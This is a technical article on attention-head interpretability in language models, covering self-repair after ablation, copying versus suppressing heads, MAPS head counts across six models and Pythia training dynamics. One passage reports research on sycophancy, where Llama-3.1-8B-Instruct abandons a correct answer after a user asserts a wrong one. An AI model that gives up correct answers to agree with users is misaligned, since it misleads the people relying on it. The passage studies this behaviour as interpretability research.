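In the indirect object task, the three name movers of GPT-2 Small contribute more to the right answer than any other heads. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three at once, they were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5% from its usual 3.56. They repeated their path patching on the ablated model to see which heads had taken over, and named the eight with the largest direct effects backup name movers.

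In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like name movers. Two others attend to both names equally and copy both, which adds nothing to the logit difference, so a search for heads that increase it would miss them.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the knockout of the name movers and found that the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%. The backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise had kept the logit difference from falling further, they removed the name movers again but froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

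Removing the name movers also made the negative name movers reduce the logit difference much less, which helped preserve performance on the task.

### How a suppressing head hides the value of a copying head

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. A suppressing head can cause it without taking over the removed head's function. Suppose a copying head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a later suppressing head subtracts half of what the copying head adds. Together they contribute 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. If the copying head is removed, the suppressing head has nothing to suppress, so both contributions are zero. The logit difference falls by only 1.5, so the copying head appears to contribute 1.5, although it adds 3.

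Both numbers are correct. The direct effect of +3 measures what the head writes, while the fall of 1.5 measures what the model loses when the head is removed.

Now add a backup head that contributes nothing in the intact model and +1 when the copying head is gone. (It acts after the suppressing head, so the suppressing head can't respond to it.)

| Component | Intact model | Copying head removed | Change |
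|---|---|---|---|
| Copying head | +3 | 0 | −3 |
| Suppressing head | −1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Backup head | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | +1.5 | +1 | −0.5 |

The copying head now appears to be worth only 0.5. McDougall and colleagues divide the credit for this kind of repair among the later components. If x_c is component c's contribution to the logit difference before the ablation and y_c is its contribution afterwards, its share of the self-repair is

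(y_c − x_c) / Σ_i (y_i − x_i)

where the sum covers all the components downstream of the ablated heads. In the example, the suppressing head's share is 1.5/2.5, or 60%, and the backup head's is 40%.

In GPT-2 Small, the two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, account for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are ablated. This is a share of the net self-repair, so a component that works against self-repair has a negative share, and the other shares then add up to more than 100%. The figure comes from one task in one small model, so it isn't a general estimate of how much self-repair comes from suppression.

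McDougall and colleagues attribute nearly all of this 39% to copy suppression because the negative heads' preference for "Mary" depends on the name movers. When L10H7 received the name movers' output from a different sentence, it lost most of this preference. In the same test, the gap between L11H10's attention to "Mary" and to the first "John" shrank to 0.0006. A head that attends equally to two names lowers both logits by about the same amount, so the difference between them barely changes. After the knockout, the heads may therefore still suppress names, but they no longer suppress "Mary" in particular.

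### Backup heads respond in the opposite way

When the name movers are removed, negative heads and backup heads change their attention in opposite directions. Because their OV circuits also have opposite signs, both changes raise the logit difference.

| | Negative name movers | Backup name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to "Mary" while the name movers copy her name | Increased | Reduced |
| Effect of attending to "Mary" | Lowers her logit | Raises her logit |
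| Response when the name movers are removed | Attend to her less and suppress less | Attend to her more and copy more |

McDougall and colleagues found evidence for this in the weights. They passed each of 141 single-token names through a name mover's OV circuit and used the result as the query of a later head. In the negative heads, the attention score for the copied name ranked near 1st of the 141, which means the name mover makes these heads attend to that name more. In the backup heads it ranked near 141st, which means the name mover makes them attend to it less.

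It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. When the researchers removed the part of the name movers' output that lies along the unembedding vector for "Mary", and so directly predicts that name, most backup heads contributed about as much as before. They must therefore be responding to something else in the output. The negative heads respond partly to the prediction itself, as copy suppression requires, so an explanation of one group can't simply be reversed to explain the other.

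### When removing a suppressing head seems to help

Ablation can also make a useful suppressing head look like a defect. When Wang and colleagues removed the direct effect of head 10.7 or 11.10 in GPT-2 Small, the logit difference on the indirect object task rose sharply. On ordinary web text, however, removing 10.7's direct effect raises the average loss by about 0.01.

The two results are consistent because the indirect object task is unusual. Its right answer is always a name that other heads are copying from the context, so suppressing that name always hurts performance. On web text, a repeated word is often a wrong guess, like "love" after "All's fair in love and", so suppressing it can lower the loss.

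Whether removing the same heads helps or hurts can depend on the task. When a prompt contains a false statement, cutting off the attention of 10.7 and 11.10 to the false word makes GPT-2 Small repeat the falsehood more often. Some tasks also depend on suppression. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a model that places digits in a grid with rows, columns and boxes, as in Sudoku. Some of its heads attend to the digits already placed in a column and lower the logits of those digits for every cell in that column. Mean-ablating these heads removes the suppression, so the model loses one of the constraints it needs to solve the puzzle.

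A narrow task can therefore only measure how often the suppressed token was the right answer on that task, so it can't establish whether a suppressing head is useful to the model.

### Two suppressing heads in a row

L11H10 is one layer after L10H7 and can read its output, so the two heads also compensate for each other's ablation. Suppose the earlier layers give "love" a logit 4 above the alternatives, and each head halves the lead in its input. L10H7 reduces the lead from 4 to 2, and L11H10 then reduces it to 1.

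| Part of L10H7's output removed | L10H7 subtracts | L11H10 subtracts | Remaining lead of "love" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All of it | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the path to the logits | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Only the path to L11H10 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

L10H7 subtracts 2 from the lead, but removing it completely raises the lead by only 1, because L11H10 then receives a stronger prediction and suppresses it more. Removing only L10H7's path to the logits recovers the full direct effect of 2. Removing only its path to L11H10 causes too much suppression, because L10H7 still lowers the logit while L11H10 suppresses as much as it would if L10H7 were absent.

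Excess suppression of this kind would explain why the path through L11H10 accounts for up to half of the extra loss from ablating L10H7's indirect paths on web text. But it should also change the predictions noticeably, and McDougall and colleagues were surprised to find that leaving that path intact made little difference to the KL divergence from the normal predictions. This explanation may therefore be incomplete.

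### Self-repair in other models

Language models can learn to compensate for ablations without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the reason GPT-2 Small had learned to compensate, but *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports compensation in models trained without any form of it. When the researchers ablated one attention layer while the model recalled a fact, another layer made up for part of the loss. They also found that late feed-forward layers tend to lower the logit of the model's top prediction. This could produce the same kind of repair as a suppressing head, since these layers would lower the logit less after an ablation had weakened the prediction.

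The final layer normalisation causes some self-repair without any response from later heads or feed-forward layers. It divides the residual stream by a measure of its size just before the unembedding. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the divisor shrinks and the contributions of the remaining components grow. Suppose a head contributes 3 to a logit difference of 10, and removing it shrinks the stream by 10%. The remaining 7 becomes 7/0.9, or about 7.8, so the logit difference falls by about 2.2 instead of 3.

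*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) isolates this effect in Pythia-160M, using a head in the last attention layer. This head is also numbered L11H10 but is unrelated to the one in GPT-2 Small. Attention and feed-forward layers run in parallel in this model, so only normalisation can respond to the head's removal, yet self-repair still occurs.

Normalisation explains little of the self-repair by backup heads in GPT-2 Small. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation at its original scale, the backups kept about 80% of the growth in their effects.

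Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair usually isn't a reaction to damage. In the example of the copying head worth +3, the suppressing head always subtracts half of what it receives. Ablating the copying head leaves it nothing to subtract, but doesn't give it a new role. A single ablation can't distinguish such a head from one that switches on when something breaks, because it measures the response at only one level of damage.

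They therefore varied the damage in steps. In four instruction-tuned models, they found one or two neurons in each that carried much of the model's judgement of whether a statement was true. They moved these neurons gradually from their value on a true statement to their value on a matching false one, or the reverse. If λ is the strength of the original signal, a later component's contribution to the right answer was close to

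own + γλ

where λ = 1 is the intact model, λ = 0 is halfway between the two statements, and λ = −1 is a complete swap. "Own" is the component's contribution at the halfway point, and γ is its response to the signal. Of the 81 components they tested in this way, 68 had a reliable slope γ, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These 52 components, which they call counterweights, contributed more to the right answer as the signal weakened.

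This scale also shows how arbitrary an ablation can be. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 2 on the false version. The midpoint is 3, so a value v corresponds to λ = v − 3. Setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −3, far past the false statement's λ of −1, even though the experimenter meant only to remove the neuron's information. Mean ablation usually gives a λ closer to 0, but λ can still be far from 0 when the neuron's values on the two statements are close together.

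On the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. A counterweight can be a copying head as well as a suppressing one. A backup head that copies more when the name movers weaken also has a negative γ, because γ describes how the head responds to another component, not the sign of its OV circuit.

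This account fits the backup heads better than the usual description, "dormant", because their direct contribution was already 0.57 before the knockout. It also fits Gong and colleagues' finding that removing more of the name movers increased the backups' response. But three of the ten heads didn't fit the law, and the tests in the larger models covered only one task, so it is too early to say that all self-repair works this way.

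### Ablating both ends of a ranking

Researchers can avoid overlooking suppressing heads by giving each head a signed score and ablating heads from both the top and the bottom of the ranking. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) did this in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, using six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families. Each model had to find one relevant statement in a text of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and answer a question from the statement's meaning, because it could not copy the answer by matching words.

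They calculated how much each head's output from source position j adds to the logit of the right answer, y:

φ_j = A_tj u_y · W_OV x_j

This is the head's direct effect, split by source position. If the relevant statement has n tokens and the whole text has N, the head's score is

S = Σ_inside φ_j − (n / (N − n)) Σ_outside φ_j

averaged over the answer tokens. The second term estimates how much the head would contribute from an ordinary stretch of text of the same length.

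To ablate a head, the researchers replaced its query with an average one, so that its attention no longer depended on the question. They measured the answers with ROUGE-L, which compares the wording of an answer with the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the top 50 heads reduced ROUGE-L from 0.401 to 0.000, while recall of facts learned in training and simple arithmetic stayed near normal. Ablating the 50 heads with the most negative scores made little difference in any of the six models, about the same as ablating random heads.

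Gema and colleagues interpret the bottom heads as ones that raise the logit of the right answer, but mostly from positions outside the relevant statement. They don't claim that suppressing heads are unimportant for the task. Some of the bottom heads could instead be suppressing heads, because the formula also gives a negative score to a head that attends to the statement and lowers the answer's logit.

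The second explanation is more plausible for strongly negative scores. With a 12-token statement in a text of 3,000 tokens, the formula divides the contribution from outside the statement by 249. A score of −1 could come from a head that lowers the answer's logit by 1 through tokens inside the statement, or from one that raises it by 249 through tokens outside, which is hardly realistic. Scores close to zero could come from either kind of head. Telling them apart would require examining the formula's two terms separately before the ablation.

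ROUGE-L could also hide some of the effect of removing suppressing heads. If a model already gives the right answer, raising that answer's logit doesn't change the text it produces.

A large direct contribution doesn't guarantee that a head is important by itself either. Gema and colleagues compared their top ten heads with the top ten found by patching activations, and the two lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) gives a more extreme example from models that write the wrong sign in a mathematical answer. The researchers ranked heads as "pushers", which favour the wrong sign, and "correctors", which oppose it, and ablated heads of both kinds. The strongest pusher in Qwen-2.5-72B added 0.36 to the wrong sign's lead. Ablating it reduced the lead by only 0.17 on average and corrected none of 147 errors. Self-repair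 could explain the difference, but these two numbers aren't enough to establish it.

The bottom of a ranking isn't always expendable. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers ranked heads by SHAP values, which divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs. For one task, zeroing a few heads from either end gave the largest model up to 271 more correct predictions. Zeroing too many made every correct prediction wrong. In the model with 3 billion parameters, this collapse came after removing 200 positive heads but only 100 negative ones on one task, and after 400 and 200 on another. (A negative SHAP value isn't evidence of a suppressing OV circuit, so these heads may have had other functions.)

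### Searching only for helpful components

Many methods for finding circuits keep only the components that help most with a task. McDougall and colleagues warn that these methods can miss negative heads and so misdescribe how the model works.

The usual check, which compares a circuit's logit difference with the full model's, might not reveal that the circuit is missing heads. Wang and colleagues tested a simplified circuit that left out both the negative and the backup name movers, ablating everything outside it. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while their more complete 26-head circuit, which includes both groups, was off by 0.46. Leaving out the suppressing heads raises the logit difference, which probably makes up for the loss of helpful heads.

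They therefore proposed a stricter test, called completeness. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model and C the proposed circuit. For any set K of heads in the circuit, removing K should affect the circuit and the model in the same way, so

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. If K is the three name movers, the simplified circuit loses its main way of copying "Mary", while the full model still has its backups. The 26-head circuit did well when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference, so even this circuit leaves out a good deal.

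Gong and colleagues look for missing backup heads by ablating each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed. They then rank heads by how much the effect of ablation grows. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method doesn't just find heads that matter in any damaged model.

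Even this method is biased towards copying heads. It ranks heads by how much their effect grows after the knockout, but a suppressing head's effect should shrink when it has less to suppress. The negative name movers should therefore rank near the bottom, and a researcher who reads only the top of the list will miss them again.

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) studies heads that respond to a rule demonstrated by examples in the prompt. The researchers select heads partly by the absolute size of their direct contribution, which keeps heads with strong negative contributions as well as those with strong positive ones. They then change the rule in the examples to determine whether each head supports the right answer (a "writer") or opposes it (a "canceller"). They keep these roles fixed when they ablate the two groups, separately and together, on new prompts. This matters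 because a suppressing head may no longer look like one after the copying heads are removed.

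## How many heads copy and how many suppress

Copying heads outnumber suppressing heads in most models surveyed. The size of the gap depends on the test, and in the Llama-3.1 models there is sometimes no gap. A count of heads doesn't measure how much each head changes the logits or how many predictions it affects.

Comparing copying and suppressing heads by number, by strength when they act, and by average effect can give different results. Suppose a model has six copying heads that each add 0.5 to the logit of a repeated word on every prediction, and one suppressing head that subtracts 3 on one prediction in twenty. There are six times as many copying heads, but when the suppressing head acts, its effect is six times as large as that of any one copying head, so it cancels all six. Averaged over all predictions, though, it subtracts only 0.15, while the copying heads together add 3.

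### How MAPS classifies a head

The broadest survey of both kinds of head comes from Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. Their method, MAPS, reads what a head does from its weights without running the model. It starts from the token-to-token matrix M and a list of word pairs that express some relation, such as a country and its capital. If D is the list of pairs (s, t), the head's relation score is

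φ = (1 / |D|) Σ_(s,t) 1[t is among the k highest entries in column s of M]

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A head that scores 0.4 for capitals strongly raises the right capital for 40% of the countries when it attends to them. For the suppressing version of a relation, MAPS looks for t among the k lowest entries of the column instead.

In copying, s and t are the same token, so the score is the share of words whose diagonal entry is among the k largest in its column. Elhelo and Geva tested this on about 440 common English words and, separately, on 113 to 134 first names, depending on the model's vocabulary. For GPT-2 XL, Phi-2 and two Pythia models, they set k to 1, so a word counts only if its own logit rises more than any other token's. For two Llama-3.1 models, they set k to 3 because the larger Llama vocabulary has more ways to write the same word.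 The scores depend only on ranks, so adding a constant to a column doesn't change them.

A head counts as implementing a relation if its score reaches 15%. As a control, Elhelo and Geva generated random matrices with the same average and spread as the real weights in each layer. In five of the six models, no random matrix reached 15% on any of the 20 relations they studied. In GPT-2 XL, five random matrices did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads. The threshold therefore separates trained heads from random matrices well, but it is a low bar for calling a head a copying head, since a head in GPT-2 XL qualifies as a name copier if it copies 20 of the 132 names.

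The two categories can also overlap. A head that copies a fifth of the names and suppresses another fifth would appear in both counts.

### Copying and suppressing heads in six models

| Model | Heads that copy words | Heads that suppress words | Heads that copy names | Heads that suppress names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 35 | 8 | 71 | 23 |
| Phi-2 | 15 | 7 | 25 | 9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11 | 5 | 27 | 9 |
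| Pythia 12B | 9 | 7 | 23 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1 | 2 | 14 | 8 |

The evidence is clearest for names. In GPT-2 XL, Phi-2 and both Pythia models, about three heads copy names for every one that suppresses them. If each of these heads were equally likely to have either sign, a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time in any one of the four models. (This treats the heads as independent, which they probably aren't.)

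For ordinary words, only GPT-2 XL has a gap between the number of copying and suppressing heads that is too large to put down to chance. If each head were equally likely to copy or suppress, a split at least as lopsided towards copying as Phi-2's 15 to 7 would occur about 7% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as Pythia 12B's 9 to 7 would occur about 40% of the time. The six models together have 73 heads that copy words and 29 that suppress them, but almost half of the copying heads are in GPT-2 XL. Without it, the totals are 38 and 21.

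The Llama-3.1 models don't show a consistent gap between the numbers of copying and suppressing heads. The 8-billion-parameter model has three of each for names, and the 70-billion-parameter model has one head that copies words and two that suppress them. These counts are too small to support a conclusion either way, and the reversal in the larger model depends on the threshold. Its best word copier scores 0.22 and its best word suppressor 0.18, so raising the threshold from 15% to 20% would leave one copying head and no suppressing heads.

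Several features of the Llama models also make their counts hard to compare with the others:

- Llama-3.1's vocabulary has about 130,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for the other models. Elhelo and Geva list 13 Llama tokens that mean "water", including versions with different capitals and punctuation and a few in other languages. A head that raises all of them can easily leave the exact token it attended to outside the top three.
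- These models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Heads in the same group often implement the same relations, so three suppressing heads could come from a single shared value matrix.
- For Llama-3.1 70B, the researchers used raw embeddings because these gave better results. For the other models they used effective embeddings, and this choice can change the sign of a diagonal entry.

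### Other relations show the same gap

Heads that promote words related to the attended token also usually outnumber heads that suppress them. For example, a head attending to "France" may promote or suppress "Paris", and a head attending to "big" may promote or suppress "bigger". MAPS counts both kinds of head for 104 combinations of a model and a relation. More heads promote the related word in 87 of these, the counts are equal in 13, and more heads suppress it in 4, by one head each time.

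The 104 comparisons overlap a lot, because one head often implements several relations. A head that suppresses "big" is also likely to suppress "bigger", just as head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small lowers "wrapping" when it attends to "Wrap". This may be why Phi-2 has as many as 29 heads that suppress comparatives, compared with 47 that raise them.

When each head is counted only once, between 20% and 36% of the heads that reach the threshold for any relation reach it for at least one suppressing relation, depending on the model. The rest only raise the words in question.

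### Removing the copying heads

Elhelo and Geva checked their classifications by removing heads and testing the model on the matching task. For name copying, the prompt shows two names repeated after arrows and then a third name to repeat. They set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last position of the prompt and compared the result with that of removing the same number of random heads, averaged over five runs.

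| Model | Heads above the threshold for copying names | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After removing them | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 71 | 133 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 27 | 143 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| Pythia 12B | 23 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3 | 70 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 14 | 205 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

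This is good evidence that heads with high scores do the copying. The damage was also fairly specific, since removing the same 70 heads in Llama-3.1 8B lowered average accuracy on two unrelated tasks only from 0.94 to 0.90.

The test doesn't validate the counts, however, because the researchers removed many more heads than had reached 15%. They removed heads with any score above zero, up to a limit of 150, or 250 in the largest model. In Llama-3.1 8B, 70 heads score above zero, meaning that each raises at least one of the 134 names into its top three tokens. If the top three tokens were random, only about three of the model's 1,024 heads would do so. The model therefore has 3 or 70 heads that copy names, depending on whether a head has to copy 15% of the names or just one.

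The count matches the model's behaviour even less closely for ordinary words. Only two heads in Llama-3.1 8B reach the threshold for copying words, but removing the 150 highest-scoring heads reduced copying accuracy from 1.00 to 0.06. In Pythia 12B, nine heads reach the threshold, but removing 150 heads reduced accuracy only to 0.68. A model can evidently rely on many weak copying heads that fall below the threshold, and the same may be true of suppression.

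Elhelo and Geva didn't remove suppressing heads. This task would have been unsuitable for testing that in most of the models, because their accuracy was already 1.00 and removing a head that opposes the right answer couldn't have raised it.

They checked the suppression scores against the heads' outputs when the model runs. They gave each model prompts such as "This is a document about" followed by a word, measured each head's direct effect on the logits, and recorded how often the expected token was among the lowest. With the head's attention restricted to the word itself, the correlation between this frequency and the score from the weights was 0.95 to 0.99 for suppressing names in the five models they tested, and 0.86 to 0.97 for copying names. A less accurate test for suppression is therefore unlikely to explain why they found fewer suppressing heads than copying heads.

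### The best suppressors are as thorough as the best copiers

Suppressing heads are less common than copying heads in most of these models, but the best of them suppress as many names as the best copying heads copy.

| Model | Best word copier | Best word suppressor | Best name copier | Best name suppressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
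| Pythia 12B | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

In four of the five models, the best name suppressor scores at least as high as the best name copier. Pythia 12B has a head that lowers each of the 113 names more than any other token in the vocabulary, while its best name copier raises only 65% of them more than any other token. For ordinary words, the best copier scores higher than the best suppressor in every model.

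Part of the drop in GPT-2 XL's suppression score, from 0.97 on names to 0.29 on ordinary words, seems to come from the test, since copying scores also fall when the test changes from names to words. The two scores therefore don't establish that the model's suppressing heads work mainly on names. With k set to 1, a head gets no credit for " water" if it lowers " Water" slightly more, and ordinary words tend to have more such variants than names do. Head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small, for example, often lowers a variant of the attended token more than the token itself.

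Like the eigenvalue copying score, these scores don't measure how far a logit moves. Evidence about the size of the effect comes from a few individual heads, such as head 19.1 in GPT-2 Medium and head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small. Researchers noticed these heads because their effects were large, so these heads are a poor guide to the strength of a typical suppressing head.

### GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and Pythia

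McDougall and colleagues identify 10.7, 11.10 and 8.10 as negative heads among the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. They define a negative head as one that mainly reduces the model's confidence in particular completions, and they picked out these three for their effects on entropy and calibration. A list made this way would leave out any weak suppressing heads, and it could in principle include a head that doesn't lower the logits of the tokens it attends to.

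MAPS counts many more copying heads in the same model. It classifies all three name movers as name copiers, along with 21 other heads, six of which are backup name movers. It also correctly identifies the two negative name movers as suppressing names. The 24 name copiers make up a sixth of the model's heads, but comparing them with the three negative heads would greatly exaggerate how much copying heads outnumber suppressing ones. A head needs to copy only 15% of the names to count as a name copier, while the three negative heads had to stand out from the whole model.

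McDougall and colleagues used their query-key test to find two good candidates for copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium. The test measures only where a head attends, and the evidence that these two heads lower logits comes from a single task. MAPS classifies all the main heads that copy names or colours in this model as name copiers, along with 31 others.

How strong copy suppression appears in Pythia depends on the measure. McDougall and colleagues describe it as weaker than in GPT-2 Small, based on how much heads lower the indirect object's logit. By MAPS, however, the best name suppressor in Pythia 12B suppresses nearly every name. The two results are compatible because a head whose OV circuit suppresses every name can still have little effect on the indirect object task if it rarely attends to the name the model is predicting.

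(The Pythia results are useful for another reason. These models trained without dropout and have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so copy suppression doesn't require either dropout or a shared matrix.)

### Negative eigenvalues in Llama

In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing mention that they kept finding Llama heads whose OV matrices had mostly negative eigenvalues. This is the most direct evidence that surveys may be missing suppressing heads, and it fits the narrow gap that MAPS found in Llama-3.1. But they don't say how many of these heads they found, which Llama models they examined, or how many heads had mostly positive eigenvalues.

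They also refer to the eigenvalues of W_OV, which can differ from those of the token-to-token matrix M. Suppose a token has the embedding e = (1, 0) and the unembedding vector u = (0, 1), and a head has W_OV = −I, where I is the identity matrix. Both eigenvalues of W_OV are −1, but the head's effect on the token's own logit is

u · W_OV e = (0, 1) · (−1, 0) = 0

If u were (−1, 0) instead, the same head would raise the logit by 1. Negative eigenvalues of W_OV show that the head subtracts part of its input. Whether this lowers the attended token's logit depends on how closely the embedding and unembedding vectors match, and many Llama models learn the two separately.

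The same researchers found no other head as clean as 10.7 when they projected heads' outputs onto the unembedding vectors. Llama models might therefore contain many heads that subtract information from the residual stream, but few that suppress individual tokens. MAPS would miss most heads that subtract information in other ways, because it checks for exact tokens at the bottom of a ranking.

### Seven induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

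Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied why a model abandons a correct answer when the user states a wrong one. They identified heads that carry the user's opinion. To test whether these were just induction heads copying the user's words, they ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on repeated sequences of 50 random tokens. They scored each of its 1,024 heads on prefix matching and on how much its output raised the right token's logit compared with random tokens.

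Seven heads were above the 95th percentile on both scores, and none of the ten main opinion heads was among them. If the two scores were unrelated, between two and three heads would be above both thresholds by chance, so the result shows that prefix matching and copying tend to occur in the same heads. It doesn't show how many induction heads the model has. A percentile threshold always selects the same share of heads, here about 51 for each score, regardless of how many copy, so a model with twice as many induction heads could also have seven above both thresholds.

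Chen and colleagues counted only the heads with the highest copying scores. Their score is negative for a head that lowers the correct token's logit, so counting the heads with the most negative scores would likewise give a count of anti-induction heads.

They also report heads in this model that may suppress a correct answer. When the user objects without proposing an alternative ("Are you sure?"), six of the ten early heads with the largest effects are not in the top ten for stated opinions. The researchers trained small classifiers on these heads' outputs, found that several could identify the original, correct answer, and concluded that the heads suppress it. But a classifier can identify an answer equally well from a head that raises its logit and from one that lowers it, so this result isn't enough to show that the heads suppress the answer.

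### A model with only two heads

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits* describes a one-layer model with two attention heads and no feed-forward layers, trained only on a symbolic version of the indirect object task with six names. The model solves the task perfectly. The first head attends to both names in the opening clause and writes roughly their sum. The second writes roughly the right name minus the wrong one, so the model is not an even split between copying and suppression, though it may look like one at first. If the first head adds *a* to both names' logits, and the second adds *b* to the right name's logit and subtracts *b* from the wrong one's, the logits are *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, so the right name wins by 2*b*.

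The first head is a copying head by its eigenvalues, but *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* doesn't show that the second is a suppressing head. Half of the eigenvalues of its OV circuit are positive, and the other half are complex with negative real parts. (The score of −0.65 that the paper describes as inhibitory belongs to this head's QK circuit.)

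The model has only one layer, so the vector at each position is the name's embedding plus a position vector, and the second head applies the same OV matrix to both parts. Apart from the attention weight, the part of the head's output that depends on the name is the same whether "Mary" is the subject or the indirect object. The head therefore can't copy "Mary" as the indirect object and suppress it as the subject. The mixed eigenvalues would fit a head that copies some names, suppresses others and attends accordingly. The published attention maps average over all the names, so they can't confirm this.

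This model therefore has one copying head and one mixed head. In the version with a single head, that head copied both names about equally and gave each a probability of about 0.5. Neither version has a head that only suppresses.

### Which counts can be compared

The MAPS survey allows a direct comparison of copying and suppression in six models, because it counts both kinds of head with the same test, reversing the sign for suppression. The other counts come from tests that measure different things and set different thresholds for counting a head.

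| Model | Measure | Threshold | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, 12 heads (Elhage and colleagues) | Eigenvalue copying score | Significantly positive | 10 copying |
| Two-head model (*Emergence of Minimal Circuits*) | Eigenvalues of the OV circuit | None | 1 copying, 1 mixed |
| GPT-2 Small, 144 heads (Elhelo and Geva) | Share of names the head raises most | 15% | 24 copying |
| GPT-2 Small, 144 heads (McDougall and colleagues) | Effect on entropy and calibration | Stands out from other heads | 3 negative |
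| GPT-2 Medium (McDougall and colleagues) | Attention to the predicted token, in the weights | Stands out from other heads | 2 candidates for copy suppression |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 1,024 heads (Chen and colleagues) | Prefix matching and copying on random tokens | 95th percentile on both | 7 induction heads |
| Llama, versions not given (McDougall and colleagues) | Eigenvalues of W_OV | Mostly negative | Several, no total |

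Ratios between numbers from different rows are meaningless. Even within the MAPS survey, comparing copying with suppression inside one model is safer than comparing models, because the vocabularies and values of k differ between models. MAPS reports that 5.9% of the heads in GPT-2 XL copy names, compared with 0.3% in Llama-3.1 8B. Yet both models depend heavily on their highest-scoring heads when repeating a name.

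### How often the heads act

A head's weights determine what it would write if it attended to a token, but they don't show how often it attends to one. Head 8.11 of GPT-2 Small copies 88% of names according to its weights. But when Elhelo and Geva ran the model on "This is a document about" followed by a name, the head copied only 23% of the names. On a prompt that demonstrates copying with two other names, it copied 92%. MAPS would classify this head as a strong name copier in either case.

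The same uncertainty applies to suppression. Half of head 10.7's total benefit to GPT-2 Small comes from 5% of completions, but this doesn't show that suppression is used less often than copying, since a typical copying head's benefit could be just as concentrated.

One reason to expect copy suppression to act less often than copying is that it has little to suppress unless the model is already predicting a token from the context, whereas a copying head can introduce that prediction itself. This puts an upper limit on how often copy suppression acts, but isn't enough to estimate the actual frequency.

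Measuring the difference would require running both kinds of head on the same ordinary text and counting how often each head's direct effect on a prediction moves an attended token's logit by more than a fixed amount. MAPS can't measure this because it leaves out the QK circuit.

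## Which comes first in training

The counts of copying and suppressing heads come from fully trained models, so they don't show which kind develops first. Researchers can study this in the Pythia models, because each has 154 public checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training). In *Copying Before Suppression*, Tejas Dahiya and Cole Blondin used these checkpoints to follow the indirect object task through training. In three small Pythia models, they found that a group of heads was already copying the wrong name when the head that would later suppress that name was doing almost nothing.

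### A temporary preference for the wrong name

An untrained model favours "Mary", the right answer, over "John", the repeated name, about half the time, by chance. In three Pythia models, that share fell early in training. At step 2000 of 143,000, Pythia 160M gave the right name the higher logit on only 31.7% of prompts. The lowest point was 29.3% in the 410M model, also at step 2000, and 36.3% in the 1B model, at step 1000. All three later became almost perfect at the task.

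Meanwhile, the smallest model improved at predicting ordinary text, and its average loss on a fixed sample fell from 3.73 at step 1000 to 3.14 at step 2000 and 2.68 at step 10,000. The dip would hardly affect this average, because it concerns two names that the model was unlikely to predict anyway. At step 2000 the repeated name had an average probability of 2.4% and the right name 1.2%, and on 98.7% of prompts the model's top prediction was neither name.

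The dip recurred in all nine of the other 160M model runs that Dahiya and Blondin checked, which differed in random seed, data order or starting weights. Accuracy fell below 50% in each run, to an average low of 27.7%. The dip also appeared with new names and sentences, and with names two tokens long.

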